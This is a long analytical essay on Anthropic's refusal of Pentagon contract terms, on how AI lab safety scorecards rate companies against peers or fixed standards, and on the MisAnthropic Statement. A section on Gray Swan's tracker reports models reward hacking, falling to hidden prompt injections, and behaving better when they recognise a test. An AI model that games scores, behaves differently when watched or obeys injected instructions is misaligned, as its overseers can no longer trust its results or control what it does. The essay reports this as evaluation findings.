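| General permission | Broad military use, with two prohibitions | "All lawful purposes", with limits |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where it is legal | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
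| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not direct weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control |
| High-stakes decisions | No separate limit known | AI may not take decisions that the same rules reserve for people |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed | No use by the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, without a new agreement |
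| Checks on use | Contract only; Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff |

The clauses on weapons differ most. Anthropic's prohibition applies whatever the department's policy is, whereas OpenAI's applies only where existing rules already require human control. OpenAI says its contract locks in the current version of those rules, but the published wording gives a version date only for the 2023 weapons directive. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which a cloud-only contract rules out. That is a real obstacle, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a weapon that receives instructions over a network.

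On surveillance, the amended clause comes close to Anthropic's position because it mentions the purchased data that Amodei had warned about. But the clause still begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and forbids only intentional or deliberate surveillance. One forum writer thought even OpenAI's leaders could not be confident how a court would read it. Anthropic had rejected a late offer from the department for a similar reason. An Anthropic spokesperson complained of "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). The text of that offer is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected.

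OpenAI has the better argument on enforcement. In March, thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* reported, partly from unnamed sources, that filters on the government version of Claude could block requests, but the evidence before Lin was that its monitoring could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not read. Anthropic therefore could not check compliance with its broad prohibition, while OpenAI says it can check compliance with its narrower limits. OpenAI's filters may still miss a good deal, because a request to summarise one person's records looks much the same whether it is part of an ordinary investigation or one of a million such requests. Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

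A later disclosure raised doubts about how strict those filters are. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described a document, released after a lawsuit, in which the department sought models with "minimal refusal rates". According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A Pentagon lawyer confirmed the document, then withdrew the confirmation. The document does not show what OpenAI agreed to, and OpenAI has not released the full contract, which could settle the matter.

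### What the refusal changed

The department soon had other suppliers. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* reported that Google, like OpenAI, updated its contract to cover classified networks, and that Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection later signed similar deals. The terms of these deals are not public, but Hegseth's January order suggests they include the lawful-use clause.

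It is unclear whether the refusal prevented any harmful use. DW quoted a Pentagon spokesman as saying the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic prevented little in the short term, and the department gave up little by accepting OpenAI's limits.

Anthropic's refusal probably changed OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's original surveillance clause did not mention purchased data, but OpenAI added a reference to it on 2 March, four days after Amodei had used it as his main example. In TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new forms of legal surveillance. Other critics also pressed OpenAI that weekend, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit, but it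 had made the issue prominent. There is much less evidence that the refusal affected the weapons clause.

OpenAI may also have been in a stronger position because the department had just banned the model that the department itself relied on for classified work. But the punishment could weaken the position of other companies. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argued that developers will hesitate to set safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

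OpenAI's contract is therefore a flawed baseline, because Anthropic's public refusal had already affected what the department could get. It doesn't show what the department would have got if Anthropic had never objected. The refusal should instead be compared with what would have happened if Anthropic had signed. The department would have had Claude for all lawful uses, and OpenAI might never have negotiated its limits in public. Unlike George's replacement in Williams's story, who has no scruples, OpenAI asked for many of the same limits as Anthropic, partly because Anthropic had explained its reasons so publicly.

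OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab and opposed the designation, but it signed without requiring either. It also said that several other frontier labs generally shared its red lines. If those labs had all insisted on Anthropic's wording, the department would have had to accept it or do without their models. OpenAI removed much of that pressure by signing on the day of the deadline.

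### Military work and the Iran campaign

Some critics object to Anthropic having any military customers. Amodei answers that democracies need AI to defend themselves. A lab could ban military work, and DeepMind's founders reportedly asked for such a ban in 2014. OpenAI had one until 2024, but TechRadar reported that the Pentagon could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, whose service had different rules.

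The department used Claude for military purposes. According to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), this use began in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* shows that the military has also acknowledged using AI against Iran, with people making the final decisions, but its headline does not name Claude.

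Claude's part in that campaign is only reported. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson cited a Guardian article on Maven, the targeting system that Palantir runs, and wrote that Anthropic's model supported Maven. The report is plausible because the campaign began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, when the department still had six months to phase Claude out. Poulson also discussed a missile strike that killed children at a school in Minab, and cited CNN's conclusion that an outdated military classification of the school was at least partly to blame. That conclusion does not show what part, if any, Claude played.

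Even if the report is true, this use may not have broken Anthropic's terms, which prohibited weapons without human control but allowed AI to help people plan attacks. Someone who opposes the campaign would therefore object to what Anthropic had agreed to.

### The verdict on the refusal

The absence baseline gives no clear answer. Amodei says Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks, while OpenAI says it held back because its safeguards were not ready. Without Anthropic, the military would probably have started using such models later. There might also have been less public argument about limits. But there might also be no appeals court ruling that lets the department exclude a supplier without showing hostile intent. Lawyers may use that ruling against other labs' safeguards unless the full court reverses it.

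Under the replacement baseline, the refusal counts strongly in Anthropic's favour, with high confidence, because an ordinary firm would almost certainly have signed. The contract was the smaller part of the risk, since its $200 million value was a ceiling and the government can pay far less. Poulson found that the department had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's contract of the same size. But Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures against it could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and Hegseth had threatened most of them before Anthropic refused. Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI is smaller than its advantage over an ordinary firm, because OpenAI also obtained limits.

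An ideal actor would also have refused, but before putting Claude on classified networks, it would have insisted on some way to check how the department used the model, perhaps through an independent inspector with a security clearance. Anthropic had no rival on those networks then, so it was in a good position to ask for this. Whether an ideal actor would have taken military customers at all depends on whether arming democracies with AI makes the world safer. Anthropic could probably have stayed at the frontier without this work in 2024, so it chose the work freely and shares responsibility for uses it agreed to but could not see.

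## Rating against peers or against a fixed standard

Investors use ESG ratings to judge companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Some raters use best-in-class scoring, which ranks a company against its peers. Others use absolute scoring, which rates it against a fixed standard that all or none may meet. A company or an AI lab can do very well under one method and badly under the other.

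### How the two kinds of rating work

MSCI, which also runs stock indexes, builds a best-in-class rating in four steps:

1. It picks a few issues that could affect profits in each industry, such as carbon emissions for power companies, and adds governance for everyone.
2. It scores each company from 0 to 10 on every issue, and expects better management from companies that are more exposed.
3. It averages these scores, using weights that depend on the industry.
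4. It rescales the average against the company's own industry and sorts the result into seven equal bands, from CCC to AAA.

The last step makes the rating relative. Roughly,

adjusted score = 10 × (company's average − industry's lowest) / (industry's highest − industry's lowest)

Sustainalytics, a rater owned by Morningstar, measures unmanaged risk on one scale for all industries. Its analysts estimate how much ESG risk a company faces, set aside the part that no management could remove, and judge how much of the rest the company manages:

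unmanaged risk = total exposure − (manageable risk × share managed)

Lower is better. A result between 10 and 20 counts as low risk, and anything from 40 up counts as severe.

In this invented example, coal companies' averages run from 2 to 5 and software companies' from 5 to 8. Each coal company has an exposure of 80, of which it could manage 50. The software company has an exposure of 25, of which it could manage 20.

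| Company | Average | Adjusted score | Best-in-class rating | Share managed | Unmanaged risk | Absolute rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best coal company | 5.0 | 10 | AAA | 70% | 45 | Severe |
| Weak coal company | 2.6 | 2 | B | 20% | 70 | Severe |
| Weak software company | 5.9 | 3 | BB | 50% | 15 | Low |

The best coal company gets the top mark when rated against its peers and the worst when rated against a fixed standard. The software company gets only BB against its peers, although its average before rescaling was higher than the coal company's. Both kinds of rating mainly measure risks to the company's value, so even the fixed-standard rating does not measure the harm a company does to the world.

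### Volkswagen and Tesla

In September 2015, the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices named Volkswagen the leader of its industry group. A little over a week later, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The company admitted that about 11 million cars had the software, and the index provider removed it from the indices in October.

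This was only partly a failure of best-in-class scoring, though people often cite it as one. The assessment relied heavily on companies' own answers and documents, and an absolute rating based on the same false information would also have been wrong. The peer comparison was a separate weakness. Later tests found that diesel cars from many makers polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, so ranking first among carmakers would have meant little even if Volkswagen had been honest.

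The Tesla case shows more clearly what ranking does. In 2022, S&P Dow Jones Indices removed Tesla from its S&P 500 ESG Index and kept ExxonMobil. To build the index, it excludes a few businesses, such as tobacco, and then every company whose ESG score is in the bottom quarter of its industry group worldwide. From the rest, it picks the highest scorers in each group until it has about three quarters of the group's market value.

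Tesla's score had hardly changed, but other carmakers had improved and pushed it into the bottom quarter. S&P also mentioned claims of racial discrimination at Tesla's California factory and the company's handling of an investigation into crashes involving its driver-assistance system. ExxonMobil only had to do well enough among energy companies to be included. Elon Musk called ESG a scam and complained that ExxonMobil was in the top ten. The index gives larger companies more weight, so ExxonMobil's place in the top ten reflected its size, not its ESG score.

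S&P's method never compares an oil company with a carmaker, so S&P had not judged ExxonMobil to be better for the world than Tesla. An absolute measure of the emissions from each company's products would have put Tesla far ahead, though an absolute measure of how each treats its workers might not have.

### Why investors still rank companies by industry

Best-in-class scoring gives companies in every industry a reason to improve, because a steelmaker can overtake another steelmaker even though it cannot become a software company. Under an absolute rating, a coal company in the example would stay "severe" until it managed more than 80% of its manageable risk. Even the best coal company manages only 70%, so the weak one could catch up with it and still be rated "severe". Ranking within industries also lets investors favour better-run companies and still invest across industries, which reduces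 their financial risk.

But a peer rating only encourages companies to get ahead of rivals. Their ranks stay the same whether they all improve by the same amount or none of them improves. A company that gives a safety method away may even lose its place when others adopt it, so this kind of rating poorly rewards a lab such as Anthropic, which says it wants rivals to copy its safeguards.

### Why raters disagree

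Raters often disagree even when they judge the same company on the same subjects. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ESG ratings from six agencies, including MSCI and Sustainalytics. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The correlation between Moody's and Standard & Poor's credit ratings is above 0.9.

Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three causes. Differences in measurement accounted for 56%, as when one agency judges a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Differences in scope accounted for 38%, because some agencies count subjects, such as lobbying, that others leave out. The weights that agencies give each subject accounted for only 6%. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall view of a company influences the scores it gives that company in particular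 categories, which they call a rater effect.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) opposed a single official method, even though it would remove the disagreement. They argued that it would entrench an imperfect measure, give companies a target to manipulate and discourage research into better measures. They thought the existing scores still contain some useful information, especially about stock returns.

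### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard for AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its summer edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

Seven outside experts did the grading. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng are professors who work on AI or its governance. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI laws. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score, on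 a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
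| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Existential safety is the weakest domain. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models used internally, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers. The experts found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit safety strategy. They graded these three above the others mainly for their research. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". According to the report's text, no company did better than C−, but the highest grade in its table is D+.

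This is the fourth edition and apparently the latest. The Future of Life Institute still listed it among the recent projects on its home page on 2 December 2026.

### What is relative and what is absolute in the index

The Future of Life Institute gave its experts grading scales based on fixed standards, meant to apply equally to companies of any size or country. Six companies received failing grades for existential safety, which could not have happened if the experts had been grading on a curve.

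Much of the report's commentary on the grades compares the companies with each other. Its first finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top", and the next is that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Meta's grade improved by only one step, from D to D+. As with Tesla, the change in rank depended partly on what others did, since Z.ai and xAI, which had also had Ds, got worse.

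The experts also read about all nine companies together, which makes comparisons hard to ignore. For instance, they described Alibaba as "stronger than expected" on safety benchmarks. A fixed standard is also not much use if graders apply it to only some companies. The report notes that the experts gave explicit weight to military work only in Anthropic's case, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on it.

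Letter grades also hide some detail. The institute seems to round them down, so Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 points. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C, though its score dropped only from 2.31 to 2.28.

Because the standard is fixed, the scores can in principle show whether a company is improving. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), 2.67 that December and 2.66 in July 2026. It stayed in first place, but its score barely changed over a year in which its models became much more capable. The comparison is rough, because the institute has added indicators since the summer 2025 edition, including one on military use, and changed the panel slightly.

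The choice of indicators is also open to dispute. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, co-founded the institute, though it says it chose experts without conflicts of interest and left the grading to them. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot measure the experts' disagreement the way Berg and colleagues did for ESG ratings.

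The weights affect the labs' grades more than their order. Existential safety counts for one sixth of the overall score. If it counted for half and the other five domains for a tenth each, Anthropic's published letter grades would give it 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.3) = 2.05, a C. OpenAI would get 1.78, a C−, and Google DeepMind 1.57, a D+. The order of the three would stay the same, but someone who cares mostly about catastrophe would have a lower opinion of each.

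The index is also vulnerable to the kind of false reporting seen at Volkswagen, because the institute, by its own account, cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are true. It also can't assess some important practices, such as how well a company protects its models from theft, because companies rarely publish the details.

### SaferAI's ratings and the peer ceiling

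SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only the companies' written safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one the company handles in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

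Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. In an earlier round, in July 2025, SaferAI had rated every company's risk management weak or worse, including Anthropic's.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
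|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The ceiling shows how much a company could improve by copying its peers, which neither a rank nor a percentage does. Anthropic could raise its score from 34% to 51% by promising only things that at least one competitor has already promised, so it can hardly call all of those promises impractical. But no company has shown that it can fully meet the criteria behind the remaining 49 points. In risk analysis, which includes saying how much risk is acceptable, a company that copied the best of the others would still score only 28%.

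The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's four headings for its own frameworks domain and gave Anthropic a B−, which is 2.7 out of 4.3, or 63% of the maximum. That is nearly twice SaferAI's figure. The two rated different versions of Anthropic's policy, but the newer version had dropped the promise to pause, so the policy probably didn't become twice as good. More likely, SaferAI expects what a nuclear regulator might expect, while the institute's experts expected less. An absolute grade therefore depends on who sets the standard, and a reader needs to know what full marks would require.

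SaferAI's method also has limits that its staff acknowledge. It rates companies' written promises rather than their conduct, so a company that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it would score well. It also mostly checks whether a promise exists, not how good it is.

Other scorecards rank the companies differently because they measure different things. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Anthropic 27%, DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. It assigned a fifth of the total to preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers, a category DeepMind led with only 8%. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only how much companies disclose. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported that IBM came first with 95 out of 100, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle. IBM's models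 are far from the frontier, so its first place has little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Gray Swan's tests of model behaviour

A company's policies may be a poor guide to how its models behave. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 tests. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and the other results come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

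| Test | Model | Company | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 2.3% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | 2.5% |
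| Prompt injection | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
| Prompt injection | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

Google DeepMind has some of the best results on one test and some of the worst on the other, though for different models. Anthropic doesn't lead either test, but it is close behind the leader on prompt injection. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on reward hacking. An average across the 17 tests would hide differences like these from a customer worried about one kind of failure.

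Failure rates are absolute, so a reader can use them to estimate risk in practice. An attacker who made up to 15 attempts got past Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. If 100 attackers each did the same independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so even the model with the best result is not safe to leave unsupervised with hostile material.

The rates depend on the test, however. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios for reward hacking, and a different 25 might have changed the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, though probably not the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real use, which is a known problem with OpenAI's Astra models. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, whose model still had the worst result in the table.

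### What "first" means and what C+ means

Two news reports show how differently people can read the summer index. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, contrasted Anthropic's first place with Claude's reported role in the Iran campaign. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) began with the weakened promises that the experts had criticised across the industry. Krishan's contrast is ironic only if first place means that a company is safe, which a C+ does not support.

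First place is useful to someone who has to choose among the nine companies, such as a customer or a job applicant. It means that these experts rated Anthropic's published practices above those of the other eight. It doesn't show how large the gap is or whether any of the nine is good enough. A rank also depends on which companies are rated. Google DeepMind was third of seven in summer 2025 and third of nine a year later, which sounds better, but the two additional companies both scored below 1.

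The grade is more useful to a regulator, who has to decide whether the industry needs stricter rules. No company ran trials with its current flagship model to measure how much the model helps people do harm. A ranking would not show this omission because all the companies share it, but an absolute standard lowers every company's grade for it. The grade is less useful to a customer choosing a frontier model, because no company that sells one has an A.

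Neither figure shows how much better a lab is than an ordinary firm would be in its place. First place comes closer, but the labs being compared have influenced each other, and the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI may be small partly because one copied the other. A grade also doesn't separate what a company chose to do from what the law required. According to the report, the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation, and California's law now requires some of what the American companies get credit for.

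Krishan also reports that Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, said Anthropic's military limits restrict kinds of use rather than outcomes, so a fatal mistake by Claude might not break any of them. Amodei had made a similar point about the school strike. He said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that its use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a person made the final decision. Nong's criticism also applies to the scorecards, since most of the 37 indicators concern what a company has written, tested or disclosed. The main exceptions are safety benchmarks and the record of serious incidents.

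### Why a scorecard misses the effect of founding the lab

None of the indicators measures what would have happened if nobody had founded the company. A lab could publish excellent safety reports, protect its whistleblowers and test its models thoroughly, and still have made the world more dangerous by starting another race.

Suppose two labs each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total chance 1 − 0.98², or about 4.0%. A more careful lab then enters with a 1% chance of its own. It deserves the best grade of the three, but the total rises to 1 − 0.98² × 0.99, or about 4.9%. If the careful lab's example leads both rivals to cut their risk to about 1.5% each, the total returns to 4.0%, and any further reduction makes the world safer than it was before the lab entered. The careful lab gets the same grade in every case. Its rivals' grades may rise,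 but the scorecard wouldn't show that the careful lab caused the improvement.

One forum writer raised a similar doubt about a scorecard that rated OpenAI and Anthropic the least bad. The writer thought the two labs' practices might be reasonable but their industry position was terrible for safety, because all their income depends on AI. A lab inside a large technology company has other revenue, and its employees own shares whose value depends less on AI. That argument favours Google DeepMind, though its late model card suggests that a rich parent company does not always make a lab more patient.

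The way the Future of Life Institute selects companies makes this blind spot larger. It mainly includes companies that have released the most capable models, or once did and are still investing in new ones. A lab that stopped building frontier models because it thought them too dangerous would eventually drop out of the index. Anthropic would probably not have qualified in the summer of 2022, when it kept its first Claude private. That decision did more to slow the race than most of the practices that now earn Anthropic a B.

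The index is still useful because it measures practices that a company can change. But its results can't settle an argument about the founding.

### Reporting both

A rating could give the fixed grade and the comparison with peers side by side, and SaferAI's report already comes close. For Anthropic, the published results would look like this:

| Rating | Against the fixed standard | Against peers | Best result among peers |
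|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, overall | 2.66 out of 4.3 | 1st of 9; median 0.88 | Its own |
| Future of Life Institute, existential safety | D+ | Joint 1st by letter grade; six of 9 failed | D+ |
| SaferAI, safety frameworks | 34% | 1st of 12; median 18% | 51%, combining the best of all 12 |
| Gray Swan, reward hacking | Fails 4.1% of the time | Among the top seven models | 0.8% |

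The last column shows where a company could improve by copying others and where it would have to invent something. SaferAI's finer criteria show that Anthropic has a good deal to learn from other companies, although the AI Safety Index suggests otherwise because Anthropic has or shares the best letter grade in every domain.

Raters would also need to describe in advance what each grade requires, so that a B means the same thing next year and readers can tell whether the standard is strict or lenient. They could mark which practices are already required by law. They could also add a separate line for the lab's wider effects, such as whether it sped up development or whether rivals adopted its methods. These estimates would be given as a range and kept out of the average, because they are too uncertain to combine with a count of published documents. Even a blank line would remind readers that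 the grade does not cover these effects.

Raters could also require a minimum grade before ranking companies. If they ranked companies only in domains where at least one reached a C, the summer 2026 index would have had no leader in existential safety.

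## The MisAnthropic Statement and comparison with an ideal lab

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 90 people signed a public statement saying that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signers included David Krueger, who had helped grade the AI Safety Index that put Anthropic first that summer, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the institute behind the index. Their signatures are consistent with the index, because a company can be the best of nine and still fail a fixed standard.

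### The statement and its signatories

*The MisAnthropic Statement* has three sentences and a short introduction. The signatories write that Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better versions of itself) could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of courting investors, employees and the public with "safety branding" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The introduction concedes that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain.

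The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. Constantin (2026) remarked in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they rarely agree about AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants to stop the race to superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The two could never agree on what an ideal lab would do, so the coalition has no common ideal baseline. Its members share the complaint that Anthropic's conduct does not match its image.

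It is unclear who wrote the text. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that published it, wrote in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" the coalition, but Constantin reported that it organised the statement. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) pointed out that one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, and reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found the text too strong. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, claimed that some organisations agreed in private but did not sign because they feared losing funding or good relations.

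Anthropic seems not to have answered the statement directly. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a similar accusation, a spokesperson had told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). This claim only compares Anthropic with its peers, so it could be true even if the signatories are right.

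Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier, published on 30 November, came closer to an answer. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes his call for "a speed limit on recursive self-improvement". Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, and the government could block even internal use of a model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wants every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days, with safety and security work exempt, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

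The Tech Trenches blogger objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic had also told investors in its October filing about a delay of more than a month, so the delay was not a response to the signatories.

### The nirvana fallacy and fabricated options

Critics who compare a real company with an ideal one invite an objection that the economist Harold Demsetz made in 1969, in "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint". He was answering Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets invest too little in invention. Demsetz complained that economists often compared an existing arrangement with an ideal norm, found a gap and declared the arrangement inefficient. He called this the nirvana approach, and thought they should compare real arrangements with one another. He divided the mistake into three errors:

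- **The grass is always greener.** Someone shows that a market falls short and concludes that the government should take over, without checking whether the government would do better.
- **The free lunch.** Someone treats a cost as if it could simply disappear. Arrow saw a failure in inventors' inability to insure against every risk. Demsetz answered that insurance costs something to provide, and doing without it is not wasteful if it costs more than it is worth.
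- **The people could be different.** Someone assumes better people than there are. Insured inventors may work less hard, and an arrangement that is efficient only if they never do so is not a real alternative.

Jiawei Zhang applied the three errors to AI policy in *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025). Zhang argued that some commentators assume people are more reliable than machines, or governments better than companies at controlling risk, without fully comparing them, and that others propose rules while overlooking the harm those rules would do. Zhang's third error, which differs somewhat from Demsetz's, is comparing a world with AI risks to one with no risks at all, when people already live with many dangers. This is a fair warning about ordinary harms such as biased software, but it is much less persuasive about extinction, because people have learned to live with other dangers partly by recovering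 from accidents.

The writer Duncan Sabien described a related mistake in *Fabricated Options* (2021). A fabricated option is a choice that seems available but could not exist as imagined. One of his examples is a ban on raising prices after a disaster. The ban may leave shelves empty, because high prices give sellers a reason to bring more water, yet its supporters picture people buying water at the usual price. Unlike the nirvana fallacy, which leads people to judge an arrangement too harshly, a fabricated option leads them to choose something they cannot have.

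### Testing the charges

A charge commits the fallacy only if it depends on an alternative that was never available.

| Charge | Baseline | Implied alternative | Nirvana fallacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races to build self-improving AI | Ideal | Slow down, or stay out | Yes, if the critic assumes rivals would stop too |
| Misleads people with safety branding | Ideal, but easily met | Describe itself accurately | No |
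| Weakened its safety pledges | Self-set standard | Keep them, or promise less | No |
| Lobbied for self-serving rules | Ideal, within political limits | Ask for stronger laws | Partly for SB 1047; not for the 2026 draft bill |
| Is not a safe company | Fixed standard | None needed | No, unless the critic infers that a safer lab exists |
| Recklessly amasses power | Ideal | Power spread more widely | Often |

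The charge of racing is the hardest to judge. Anthropic can slow down a little on its own, as its 14-day rule and six-week delay show, but holding back wouldn't stop others from building self-improving AI. The signatories can therefore fairly ask why it didn't slow down sooner or by more, but they can't fairly expect one company to achieve the full benefit of an industry-wide halt.

Racing towards something one fears is also consistent if one believes that others will build it anyway. Tegmark made the more specific complaint that Anthropic issues public warnings while describing self-improvement to prospective investors as a competitive advantage. The company calls the process a "virtuous cycle" in its filing, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. The two accounts can both be honest, because a dangerous method can be profitable and investors are entitled to know about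 it. But the filing gives Anthropic a financial reason to resist the limits that Amodei says may be needed.

The charges about branding and pledges can be judged without an ideal lab for comparison, because any company can describe itself accurately and Anthropic chose what to promise. The word "quietly" fits the largest change poorly, since Anthropic announced in February that it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, and Jared Kaplan discussed the decision with TIME. It better fits the May 2025 change that relaxed the rule on insiders, which drew much less attention.

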